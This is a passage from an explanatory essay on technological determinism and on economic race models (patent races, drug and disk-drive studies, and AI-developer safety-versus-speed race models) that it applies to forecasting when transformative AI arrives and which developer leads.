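In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reaches a similar view from other evidence. He estimates that only about 2–3% of scientific papers report something that another team found at nearly the same time. For US patents, a count of formal disputes over who invented first gives about 0.02%. If a discoverer abandons an idea, and the chance that someone else publishes it is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it 20 years later. For important ideas the annual chance might be 10%, which lowers the figure to 12%. Clancy concludes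 that the central ideas are fairly sure to be discovered by someone, but the more peripheral ones are not. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

War has also provided a rough test, because two groups cut off from each other should have continued along the same lines if the tree dictated what researchers did next. In work that Clancy reviews, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of scientific papers from the two sides in the First World War and found that their topics drifted further apart each year of the war. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up fields that Americans barely touched. The statistician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he found that a Soviet colleague knew a good deal about it. Clancy adds that the most important results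 may still have appeared on both sides, which nobody seems to have checked.

Transformative AI is far from a neglected idea, so this evidence supports the determinist on whether somebody will build it. It gives the determinist less support on the intermediate steps, because some of them may look unimportant until someone has taken them.

"Soon" can also mean a long time. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), which discusses later work by Potter, reports that most useful technologies came quickly once they were possible. Its example is powered flight, which became feasible in the late 1880s and which the Wright brothers achieved in 1903. That gap of about 15 years is short in the history of technology, but a forecast of transformative AI that was off by 15 years would be of little use.

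### The critics, and what a determinist can answer

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, names the Mechanize position after John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago accepts that inventions have prerequisites but thinks people choose among the inventions within reach. For example, nothing about the technology requires cyberattack tools to come before cyberdefense tools.

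Drago also disputes the history. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, and the Incas loaded cargo onto llamas but never hitched them to carts. The usual explanation, a lack of suitable draft animals, doesn't account for the absence of wheelbarrows. Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years. The comparison with Spain is also weak evidence for a forecaster, because the societies had 10,000 years to converge and only one of them had ocean-going fleets when they met.

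A determinist can answer that the wheel eventually spread everywhere. Drago replies that a theory that allows any length of delay is unfalsifiable, and this seems right about the essay as written. Barnett and colleagues could fix the problem by setting a limit on the delay, perhaps 20 years for any technology with a large and immediate benefit. Their theory would then be testable, and Potter's work suggests it might do reasonably well.

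Drago also argues that people have steered technology before. Governments subsidized renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal. The Apollo program developed technology that ordinary economic incentives would not have produced at the time. Drago says AI itself owes a lot to unforced choices. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, and released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago thinks such choices have brought general AI decades closer.

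"Decades" is hard to reconcile with the point about GPT-4. If the computing power to train it first existed around 2020, no decision by Google or OpenAI could have produced the same model much sooner, though different decisions could easily have delayed it. A missing prerequisite limits how early an invention can arrive but not how late, so choices can still affect how long after that earliest date it appears.

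Ilija Lichkovski objects more broadly that a few people and moments have enormous influence on history. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five incoming American missiles, judged it a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. If he had followed protocol, there might have been a nuclear war. Lichkovski thinks many such turning points add up over time and make technological histories diverge.

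A colleague who posts as senyakk answered in *human agency at stake* that accidents affect when a technology arrives but not whether it does, barring a catastrophe that throws humanity back to the Stone Age. In this view, people can still decide who owns the technology and who benefits. Petrov's case fits that answer fairly well, since a nuclear war would have halted technological development without changing the order of inventions. A determinist can add that accidents partly cancel out. If 25 steps must follow one another and each takes a year on average, with a standard deviation of one year, the total is 25 years, give or take about five. That works only if the delays are independent and the list of steps is the same in every history, which Lichkovski denies.

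Merton gives determinists an answer to the objection that some discoveries depend on individual genius. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he regarded one scientific genius as the equivalent of a considerable number of lesser scientists. Others would eventually have made the same discoveries, so a genius speeds up discoveries but is not indispensable to them. This argument preserves the claim that discoveries are inevitable, but it concedes that one person can affect how soon they happen.

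The researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the essay treats humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent. A civilization able to act deliberately could choose its path through the tree, and Kulveit sees a long-run trend in that direction. The determinist's best answer is that, in practice, everyone with the means to build the technology would have to hold back for as long as the temptation lasted, and in the Intelligence Rising games at least one well-resourced team usually cheated. But the failures that Barnett and colleagues list are mostly cases of one government, or a few, trying to control something that others wanted, so they are little evidence of what a well-coordinated world could do. Human cloning is the nearest thing to a test of that, and so far the restraint has held.

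### Fixed does not mean foreseeable

Even if the determinist is right about everything, a forecaster is in much the same position as before. A shuffled deck of cards has a fixed order, but nobody can say what the next card is until someone turns it over. Ogburn and Thomas apparently saw this in 1922. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, but "unknowable in advance".

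Conversely, a technological path can be easier to predict because people chose it. In the 1960s an observer could have made a decent forecast of a moon landing because the American government had announced the goal and was paying for it. An AI forecaster may likewise do better by studying AI companies' spending plans than by deciding whether the tech tree is discovered or forged.

The examples of fixed order all come from hindsight. We know that telescopes needed lenses because telescopes exist. Barnett and colleagues could say when the computing power for GPT-4 became available because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, so they had an amount to look for. Someone who held their theory in 2015 could have been confident that such a model would come, but would not have known how much computing power it needed, or even that computing power was the prerequisite to watch.

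## What economists' race models say about speed and winners

A forecaster who knew every prerequisite of transformative AI would still have to guess how hard each developer will work on the next one. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, usually by modeling firms that compete for a patent. The first firm to make the invention gets the prize, and the others get little or nothing. These race models predict both when the invention will arrive and which firm will make it, but they leave out almost everything about the technology.

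### Buying a chance of success

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, described a race in which each firm decides once, at the start, how much to spend on research. Spending more gives a firm a higher hazard rate of success, but beyond some point each further increase in the rate costs more than the last. Chance then determines which firm succeeds first.

A firm with hazard rate *x* has a probability of 1 − *e*^(−*xt*) of succeeding by time *t*. If the firms' success times are independent, the average wait for the invention is 1 divided by their combined rate, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of that rate, as in the earlier race between Alder and Birch.

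Suppose a third developer, Cedar, joins them, and the yearly rates are now 0.2 for Alder and 0.1 each for Birch and Cedar. The combined rate is 0.4, so the average wait is 2.5 years, and Alder wins half the time. If Alder doubles its rate to 0.4, the combined rate rises to 0.6, the average wait falls to 1.67 years, and Alder's chance of winning rises to two thirds. The wait falls by only a third because the other two have not sped up.

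Alder's chance would also rise to two thirds if Cedar gave up, but the average wait would lengthen to 3.3 years. So news that Alder has become the favorite might move a forecaster's expected date earlier or later.

Actual times vary widely around these averages. At a combined rate of 0.4, there is a 33% chance that somebody succeeds within a year and a 14% chance that nobody has succeeded after five. Better information about budgets would not narrow this range, because the model treats everything else as chance.

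*Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes how firms pay for research in Loury's model. Loury's firms pay a lump sum at the start, as they might for a laboratory, while Lee and Wilde's pay a running cost until somebody wins, as they might for salaries. When a new rival enters, each of Loury's firms does less research because it is less likely to win, but each of Lee and Wilde's does more. In their model, the rival makes staying in the race less valuable, so a firm gains more by ending it now. In both models, a new rival raises total effort and the invention comes sooner.

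Vickers's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), works through a simple case of Lee and Wilde's model in which research at rate *x* costs *x*²/2 a year and firms value future money as much as present money. Each of *n* firms competing for a prize worth *V* then chooses a rate of 2(*n* − 1)*V*/(2*n* − 1). With a prize of 0.3, two firms choose 0.2 each and the average wait is 2.5 years. If a third firm enters, all three choose 0.24 and the average wait drops to about 1.4 years. Each firm spends faster, but its average total spending falls from 0.05 to 0.04 because the race ends sooner. Vickers therefore thinks it somewhat misleading to call the two models' results opposite, since Lee and Wilde's concerns a rate of spending and the other a total budget. But he admits that it is hard to choose between the models.

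### Why nobody can be ahead

In both models, a firm's chance of success depends only on its current rate, so past work makes no difference. If three years pass in the race between Alder, Birch and Cedar and nobody succeeds, the average remaining wait is still 2.5 years and Alder still has a 50% chance of winning. Birch and Cedar have equal rates, so they are equally likely to win even if Birch has been working for ten years and Cedar started this morning.

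This is a property of the exponential formula, under which a firm that has not yet succeeded has learned only that its present knowledge is not enough, not how much more it needs. In models that use this formula, no firm can have a lead measured in months, and Vickers concludes that they are not, properly speaking, models of races.

The assumption that past work brings a developer no closer to success fits AI poorly, because AI developers build on their earlier models. It is more reasonable for a firm that tests unrelated chemicals at random, which may be no closer to a drug after a thousand failures.

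The models also assume that the firms' luck is independent, though rivals who bet on the same approach will tend to succeed or fail together. Vickers found that as this correlation rises, fewer firms stay in the race, while their effort rises under some conditions but not others. In the extreme case, every firm needs the same amount of knowledge to succeed. It then matters who is ahead, because a firm that is behind has no chance of winning until it catches up.

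### When a small lead ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models races in which past research does affect a firm's chance of winning. In its simplest model, two firms have hazard rates that rise with the time they have spent on research. Each firm is either in the race or out of it, and can't return after leaving. A firm researching alone would expect to profit, but if both stayed until the end, both would expect to lose money.

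Suppose Alder starts one day before Birch. Alder will always have one more day of experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival. Alder will not quit after that, so Birch would have to. Both can foresee this, so Birch never starts. Economists call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity.

Birch gives up because it has no prospect of becoming the favorite, even though it would have had almost as good a chance of winning as Alder. The result also depends on the prize being too small for both firms to expect a profit from staying in to the end. If they both could, a one-day lead would not drive either of them out.

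Fudenberg and colleagues then show how leapfrogging, in which a follower passes the leader without matching each of its steps, can keep a follower in the race. One way to leapfrog is by luck. If research has two stages, the less experienced firm may happen to finish the first stage sooner and take the lead, so it can be worth competing for a while.

Hidden progress also allows leapfrogging. In the third model, research involves no luck, but each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. In each period a firm can rest, take one step, or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a step costs 8 and a sprint costs 20. One firm, Alder, has one step left, and its rival, Birch, has two. If they finish at the same time, each has a 50% chance of the prize.

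If Birch knew Alder would take a single step, Birch would sprint and draw level. If Birch knew Alder would sprint, Birch would quit, and Alder would have wasted money on sprinting. So each has to be unpredictable. With these costs, Alder takes the single step 40% of the time and Birch sprints 24% of the time. They draw level in about 10% of races, and Birch wins about 5% of races.

A follower that is two or more steps behind quits at once. If firms get information twice as quickly, Birch competes only if it is within half a step of the leader. As the information delay shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches that of the first model, where any visible lead is decisive. A bigger prize makes sprinting more attractive to both firms and leapfrogging more likely.

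### Who tries harder, the leader or the follower?

In the race modeled by Harris and Vickers (1985), *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, two firms take turns to move towards a finishing line, with no luck or hidden information. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its behavior only at the start, if at all. A firm that values the prize more, is more patient, or makes progress at lower cost may deter a rival that is closer to finishing.

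When luck affects progress, the follower has a reason to keep racing. In Harris and Vickers (1987), *Racing with Uncertainty*, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, find the same pattern in a two-stage race.

An earlier version in Vickers's thesis shows how much this matters. The first firm to complete a given number of stages wins, and effort costs the same as in the example with the prize of 0.3. The rates in the table below come from the thesis, scaled to that prize, and the chances and waits follow from those rates.

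| Stages left for Alder | Stages left for Birch | Alder's rate | Birch's rate | Chance that Alder wins | Average wait for the invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 80% | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 50% | 10.9 years |
| 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 94% | 15.8 years |

In the second row, Alder would win 75% of the time if both worked equally hard. The extra five points come from Birch's discouragement. When Birch is two stages behind, this effect adds about seven points, raising Alder's chance from 88% to 94%.

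The waiting times are more surprising. In both of the last two rows, the two firms have a total of four stages left, but the invention takes about five years longer if Alder has a big lead, even though Alder is then only one stage from finishing. This is because a firm with a comfortable lead has little reason to hurry. On this model, a forecaster who learns that one developer has pulled well ahead should be more confident about the winner and may have to push back the expected date of the invention.

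The size of the delay depends heavily on the assumption that firms don't care when they get the money. If they did care, a leader with no rival would still want the prize soon, so the delay would be shorter. The rates also depend on one particular cost formula, and Vickers presents them as an illustration.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, finds conditions under which the follower works harder than the leader. In this model a firm's hazard rate has two parts:

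hazard rate = λ*u* + γ*z*^ψ

Here *u* is the firm's current effort and *z* is the stock of knowledge from its past effort. λ and γ set how much each contributes, and ψ sets whether knowledge becomes more or less useful as it accumulates. If γ is zero, past work has no value and the model reduces to the older kind of race in which nobody can be ahead.

A firm with a large stock of knowledge tends to ease off because it already has a good chance of success without much more work. For example, a biologist with hundreds of bacterial cultures growing may get the answer from one of them even without starting more today. The follower has less knowledge to rely on and eventually works harder than the leader, though it may work less early in the race if knowledge becomes more useful as it accumulates. In the staged models, total effort usually peaks when the two firms are level, but it need not do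 so here.

Doraszelski's main example is the race to sequence the human genome. In 1998 the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which was well ahead. The project sped up greatly and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, but by Doraszelski's account Celera produced the first draft, in 2000. In models where a follower gives way to the leader, Celera should have eased off. The example fits Doraszelski's model only in part, though, because the leader didn't ease off either.

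### One small lead, four forecasts

The models predict different winners mainly because they rest on different assumptions about whether progress accumulates, whether rivals can see it, and how random it is. Suppose Alder is slightly ahead of Birch and the two are otherwise equal. The figures for the delayed and staged races come from the examples above, in which Alder has one step or stage left and Birch has two.

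| Model | Does past work count? | Can rivals see it? | Is progress random? | Chance that Alder wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loury; Lee and Wilde | No | Makes no difference | Yes | 50% |
| Vickers, staged race | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, delayed information | Yes | After a delay | No | 95% |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, visible head start | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100%, because Birch quits |

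Alder's visible head start is decisive even though the moment of discovery is random, because Birch can never overtake Alder in experience. In the staged race, however, luck also decides who finishes each stage first, so Birch can take the lead.

A head start is decisive only if there is room for just one winner, and the model with delayed information also assumes a winner-takes-all prize. None of these models includes a disaster that would hurt every developer at once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds one to a race between AI firms.

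A forecaster can't tell which of these assumptions hold from the size of the lead. A six-month lead might make no difference or end the race, depending on how the technology advances and what the follower knows. So economists have looked at how firms in real industries behave.

### Drug companies that did not race

Textbooks often illustrate patent races with two drug companies, and the industry seems to fit. After Squibb patented the blood-pressure drug captopril in 1977, rivals followed with at least eleven other drugs that work the same way. Cockburn and Henderson, in *Racing to Invest* (1994), tested whether such firms really race, using about 20 years of confidential records of individual research programs at ten large companies. Five of the companies were American and five European, and together they did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. Cockburn's *Racing to Invest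 – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?* (1999) explains the work for a general audience.

Cockburn compares the simplest race model to the Klondike gold rush, where everybody rushes in when someone finds gold, and the more nuggets others dig up, the fewer are left. If drug research works the same way, a scientific breakthrough should set off a burst of spending by all the firms, and each firm's returns should fall as its rivals succeed. Cockburn and Henderson identified breakthroughs in several ways, including a list of each year's 100 most cited life-science papers. They measured success by counting important patents, those a company had filed in at least two of the United States, Europe and Japan.

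The study found no rush to spend. Almost the only thing that predicted a program's budget was its budget the year before. After accounting for events that affected every firm, the study found that a firm's spending was only weakly related to its rivals' spending.

The prediction about nuggets failed more clearly, because the relationship was the opposite of the one predicted. A firm whose rivals were 10% more productive than average, in patents per research dollar, was itself about 2% more productive. Cockburn and Henderson think knowledge was spilling over from one firm to another. In the race between Alder, Birch and Cedar, a success by Alder would then raise the other two's hazard rates. Spillovers like this bring later inventions sooner and make it harder for any competitor to build a large lead.

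This is good evidence against the Klondike model but weaker evidence against racing in general. As Cockburn points out, a follower that has given up also doesn't react to the leader's spending, so a race that is already over can look like no race. But companies seldom closed research programs, which doesn't fit with followers dropping out as soon as they fall behind. The study also covers only drug discovery, and firms may behave differently in the costly trials that follow. And drug research offers many prizes, since patients respond differently and a doctor may want several similar drugs to choose from.

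### Disk drives, where followers innovated more

In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Lerner studied computer disk drives because racing should be easy to detect in that industry. A firm with the densest storage could take a lot of business from its competitors, and density is easy to compare. Lerner tested whether a firm's position relative to the leader helped explain its decision to innovate, controlling for technological opportunity, difficulty in raising money, and firms entering and leaving the industry.

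Lerner found that firms behind the leader innovated more. The effect was weaker where strategy should matter less, such as when a firm made disk drives for its own computers or when many new firms entered the market. That makes it more likely that followers were responding to rivals. If they had innovated more only because copying is easy, there would be less reason for the effect to weaken in those cases.

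Harris and Vickers's model, in which the leader tries harder than the follower, does badly on this test. So do models in which the follower quits as soon as it falls behind. Doraszelski's model does better, and Doraszelski cites Lerner in support of it. But Lerner studied innovation, while the models are about effort. A follower might produce more innovations from the same effort because the leader has already shown what is possible.

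Disk-drive makers also ran many races in succession, and Vickers's thesis shows that this can change who wins. In a series of patent races, fierce price competition lets the firm with the better technology win each new patent and pull further ahead. When competition is less fierce and innovations are modest, the firm that is behind has more to gain from the next patent, so the lead changes hands. A forecaster would therefore need to know how rivals compete for customers as well as how they do research.

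Leading disk drive firms sometimes kept their lead. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* uses data from 1977 to 1997 to test a model with several generations of drives. Small firms sold their innovations themselves when they pioneered a new generation or improved a young one. In mature generations, they licensed their innovations and the leaders stayed ahead. A follower's best chance may therefore come when the technology changes, but averaging over all firms and years could hide this pattern.

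*Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether the payoffs to AI firms would make followers innovate more, as in the disk drive industry. The comparison makes most sense for successive releases of AI models, each of which can win customers from the last. It is less useful for a race to a single decisive invention, after which the follower might have no next round to win.

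The drug and disk-drive studies test who invests and who innovates, but neither tests the formula for the invention date. Testing it would require knowing the firms' hazard rates before the invention arrived. Economists can estimate those rates in an industry that produces hundreds of inventions by looking at how often they come, but the first transformative AI will provide only one observation.

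## Race models made for AI

Unlike the patent-race models, race models made for AI include the danger that hurried work causes a disaster that hurts every developer. They were built mainly to study safety policy, so a forecaster has to work out what each one implies about pace and about who leads.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the model that later ones usually start from. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Going from full safety to none raises a team's score as much as one extra unit of capability. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

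A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that Alder and Birch can see each other's capabilities, and that Alder is ahead by a margin of Δ. If Alder chooses safety *s*, Birch can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Birch's expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ. If Birch lets Alder win instead, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Birch has no reason to overtake as long as

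*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

Alder can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e* (or 1, if Δ is larger than *e*) and still win. With a margin of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, Alder's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 40%. If the margin is only 0.05 and the enmity is 1, the chance is 95%.

In this model, the most capable team always wins the race, however small its lead. Competition from Birch makes Alder's AI more dangerous but doesn't change who builds it. A forecaster who trusted the model would predict that the current leader will win. That certainty comes from the scoring rule, which doesn't include luck. The model also doesn't represent time, so it can't forecast how fast transformative AI will come.

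The winner is harder to predict when teams know less. The table shows results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Who wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | Either team, 50% each | 0% |
| Only their own capability | The more capable team | 33% |
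| Both capabilities | The more capable team | 42% |

In the first row, cutting corners improves a team's odds too little to be worth the risk. More information makes the winner predictable and the race more dangerous. But when enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and are public, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

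### Careless developers in short races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a set number of steps. A careful developer completes one step per round, while a careless one goes *s* times as fast but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. At 1.5 times the speed, a careless developer finishes a 100-step race in 67 rounds. Developers in the model tend to copy whichever strategy has been most successful.

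When the prize is large and close, carelessness spreads unless the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78% at this speed (*s* = 1.5). As a group, developers would do better by being careful once the chance exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, or 33%. When the prize is far away, careful developers usually do better, because what they earn along the way matters more. The number of steps is an input, so the model doesn't predict a date. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found less carelessness when a few developers had many more connections than the rest.

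In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this race in pairs. In each round, a player moved forward 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose the unsafe move about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. But they chose it more often when they were behind, and an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds that a player would move unsafely in the next round by roughly 80%.

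These patterns are tentative because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them only after their preregistered hypotheses failed. The patterns do fit Lerner's finding that disk-drive makers innovated more when they were behind. If AI developers behave the same way, followers will push harder than leaders, and leads will tend to shrink.

### The same resources, split among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of what they call doom but delays arrival. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises the industry's total speed, because each firm puts a larger share into speed.

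As an invented example, suppose an industry has 100 units of chips and researchers. Two firms with 50 units each might put 60% into speed, for a total of 60. Five firms with 20 units each might put 80% into speed, for a total of 80. The industry would be a third faster with the same resources, which a forecaster who only counts chips would miss. On this model, a merger should delay the expected date even if the merged firm keeps all the chips and staff.

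Giving every firm more resources always brings the expected date of AGI forward, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI, and extra resources make AGI less likely to end in doom. Above that number, extra resources make doom more likely, and firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do so because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

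### When firms can agree to slow down without a contract

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms whose leaders feel this way could slow down without a government forcing them to.

In their model of September 2026, each of two firms can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk at each moment of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means deliberately going slower, here at speed *g*.

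The firms' choices depend on two comparisons. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant, λ, whenever AI is ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

Each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) if both race than if both pace. If λ is less than this, the extra growth is worth the danger, and pacing can't last. If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing down alone reduces the firm's growth by (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. Both firms can therefore keep racing as long as λ is below (1 − *g*)α.

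With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard rate | What the firms do | Speed of the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other | 1 or 0.5 |
| Above 1 | Pace, if AI is not already too far ahead of safety | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the same facts support two forecasts, and AI takes twice as long to reach any given level in the slower one. A forecaster could not choose between them even with better data on profits or risks. When firms pace, AI advances exactly as fast as safety research, so a forecaster would have to predict progress in safety research instead.

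If both firms race, the leader keeps the same lead permanently, but if they pace, the leader holds back while the follower goes at full speed until they are level. A leader that slows down may therefore be choosing to give up its lead. It does this only if it expects the follower to slow down too after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the follower would never slow down, the leader earns about 1.5% less by waiting for it than by racing on.

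Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If new capabilities stay hidden for a time *L*, a firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains an advantage of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react. With a six-month delay and *g* = 0.5, the advantage is three months of full-speed progress, and the firm keeps it even if its rival then races too. In the middle range of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. At high risk, they can sustain it with any delay, but racing also becomes possible, partly because this version of the model uses a weaker test of stability. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the labs to shorten the delay.

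*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes instead that a firm that stops can never restart. Both firms advance at the same fixed speed and choose only how far to go. A firm keeps going while the next step would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the added risk of losing everything. Both eventually stop if each sees immediately when the other stops, but they may race until disaster strikes if they find out slowly enough. Each firm would also prefer to stop second, because it would then end up ahead.

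### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models takeoff, which it defines as the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs complete takeoff in 18 months. They would take 69 months under a common rule that set the same research effort for all of them to maximize their joint payoff.

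Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, so in the main case each month of delay reduces the danger. Under the common rule, a lab accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the danger by at least 0.25%, to make up for being paid later. A racing lab requires a reduction of at least 8.3%. Of this, 0.75 percentage points come from the lab's impatience combined with its counting only a third of the danger it adds, and the other 7.5 come from the fear of losing the commercial prize to a rival. Racing labs therefore devote 50% of their computing power to capability research, compared with 0.06% for labs under the common rule.

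With Gan's main values, a lab that spends a share *x* on this research finishes after

*T* = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*)) months.

Halving the share spent on capability research from 50% to 25% delays the finish by only four months. Even at 0.06%, a lab finishes in 69 months, because its stock of computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does, growing about 2,900-fold in that time. The forecast for the common rule therefore depends on nearly six years of uninterrupted growth in computing power, during which labs do almost no capability research.

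#### Where the numbers come from

Gan labels the inputs clearly. Only the last row of this table is a result.

| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | A scenario by the AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | The same scenario |
| Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause | 40% | The same scenario's figure for a regime of safety checks, which Gan applies to a pause |
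| Number of labs | 3 | The same scenario |
| Research share of racing labs | 50% | Imposed |
| Doubling time of computing power | 6 months | Assumed |
| Prize as a share of the industry's final value | 50% | Assumed |
| How much safety improves each month | 0.086 | Fitted to the 40% |
| How much a head start helps to win the prize | 0.075 a month | Fitted so that racing labs choose the 50% share |
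| Length of takeoff under a common rule | 69 months | Calculated |

The 18 months is therefore an assumption. Gan's model explains why labs would race that fast, given that they do, so citing the model as evidence for the 18 months would be circular.

Under some assumptions, no value for the advantage of a head start makes labs choose the 50% share. This happens if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, if the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8% at full speed or above about 49% after a pause, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful AI around rather than from training stronger versions.

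These limits matter because many people's estimates fall outside them. Gan notes that in surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 5% to 10%. The survey figures don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so Gan's figure should be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

When the fit fails, labs in the model may still race, but not at the imposed 50% share. Gan also varied the length of takeoff while keeping the advantage of a head start fixed.

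| Assumed takeoff at 50% research | Takeoff when labs race | Takeoff under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7 months | 63 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 69 months |
| 36 months | 39 months | 84 months |

A common rule always slows takeoff, by a factor of about two to nine. The factor depends partly on the danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule allows 0.72% research, and takeoff lasts about 48 months by Gan's formula. A common rule that could delay takeoff by at most a year would make it last 30 months.

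One lab slowing down by itself makes little difference to the pace. If it adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals cut their research from 50% to 35%, and by the same formula they finish in about 20 months instead of 18. Gan also expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to have little effect on speed, because it covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit research. Six AI and chip companies signed the accord in September 2026.

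Gan's model is almost no use for forecasting which lab will lead, because its three labs are identical, finish together and have equal chances of the prize. If one lab were a year ahead of two level rivals, it would win 55% of the time. But that figure depends on how large an advantage the model gives a head start. Gan fitted that advantage to explain why labs race so hard, rather than estimating it from records of how often early labs kept their customers.

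### One number decides whether the leader is predictable

Gan's formula for the prize is a version of the logistic contest, which Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use for two countries that are each trying to build superintelligence. If both take the same precautions, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)).

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, Δ is the capability gap, and σ is the uncertainty. Only the ratio of Δ to σ matters.

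| Uncertainty σ | Leader's chance with a gap of 1 | Leader's chance with a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 4 | 56% | 62% |

The capability gap is constant within each column. Two forecasters could agree exactly on how far ahead a country is, yet one could call the race nearly over and the other call it close to even, because they assume different values of σ. The leader always wins as σ approaches zero, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, and the current ranking becomes less useful for predicting the winner as σ grows.

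Roussel and colleagues use values of 0.1 and 0.2 for σ, which they chose to illustrate the model and didn't estimate from data. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 73% chance of winning when σ is 0.1 and a 62% chance when σ is 0.2. Gan's version measures the lead in months, and its fitted value corresponds to a σ of about 13 months, so a lab 13 months ahead of a single rival would win the prize about 73% of the time.

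A country can also improve its odds by racing while the other pauses. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing adds 0.15 units of capability and carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. A follower that is 0.15 units behind therefore has an even chance of beating a leader that pauses, whatever σ is.

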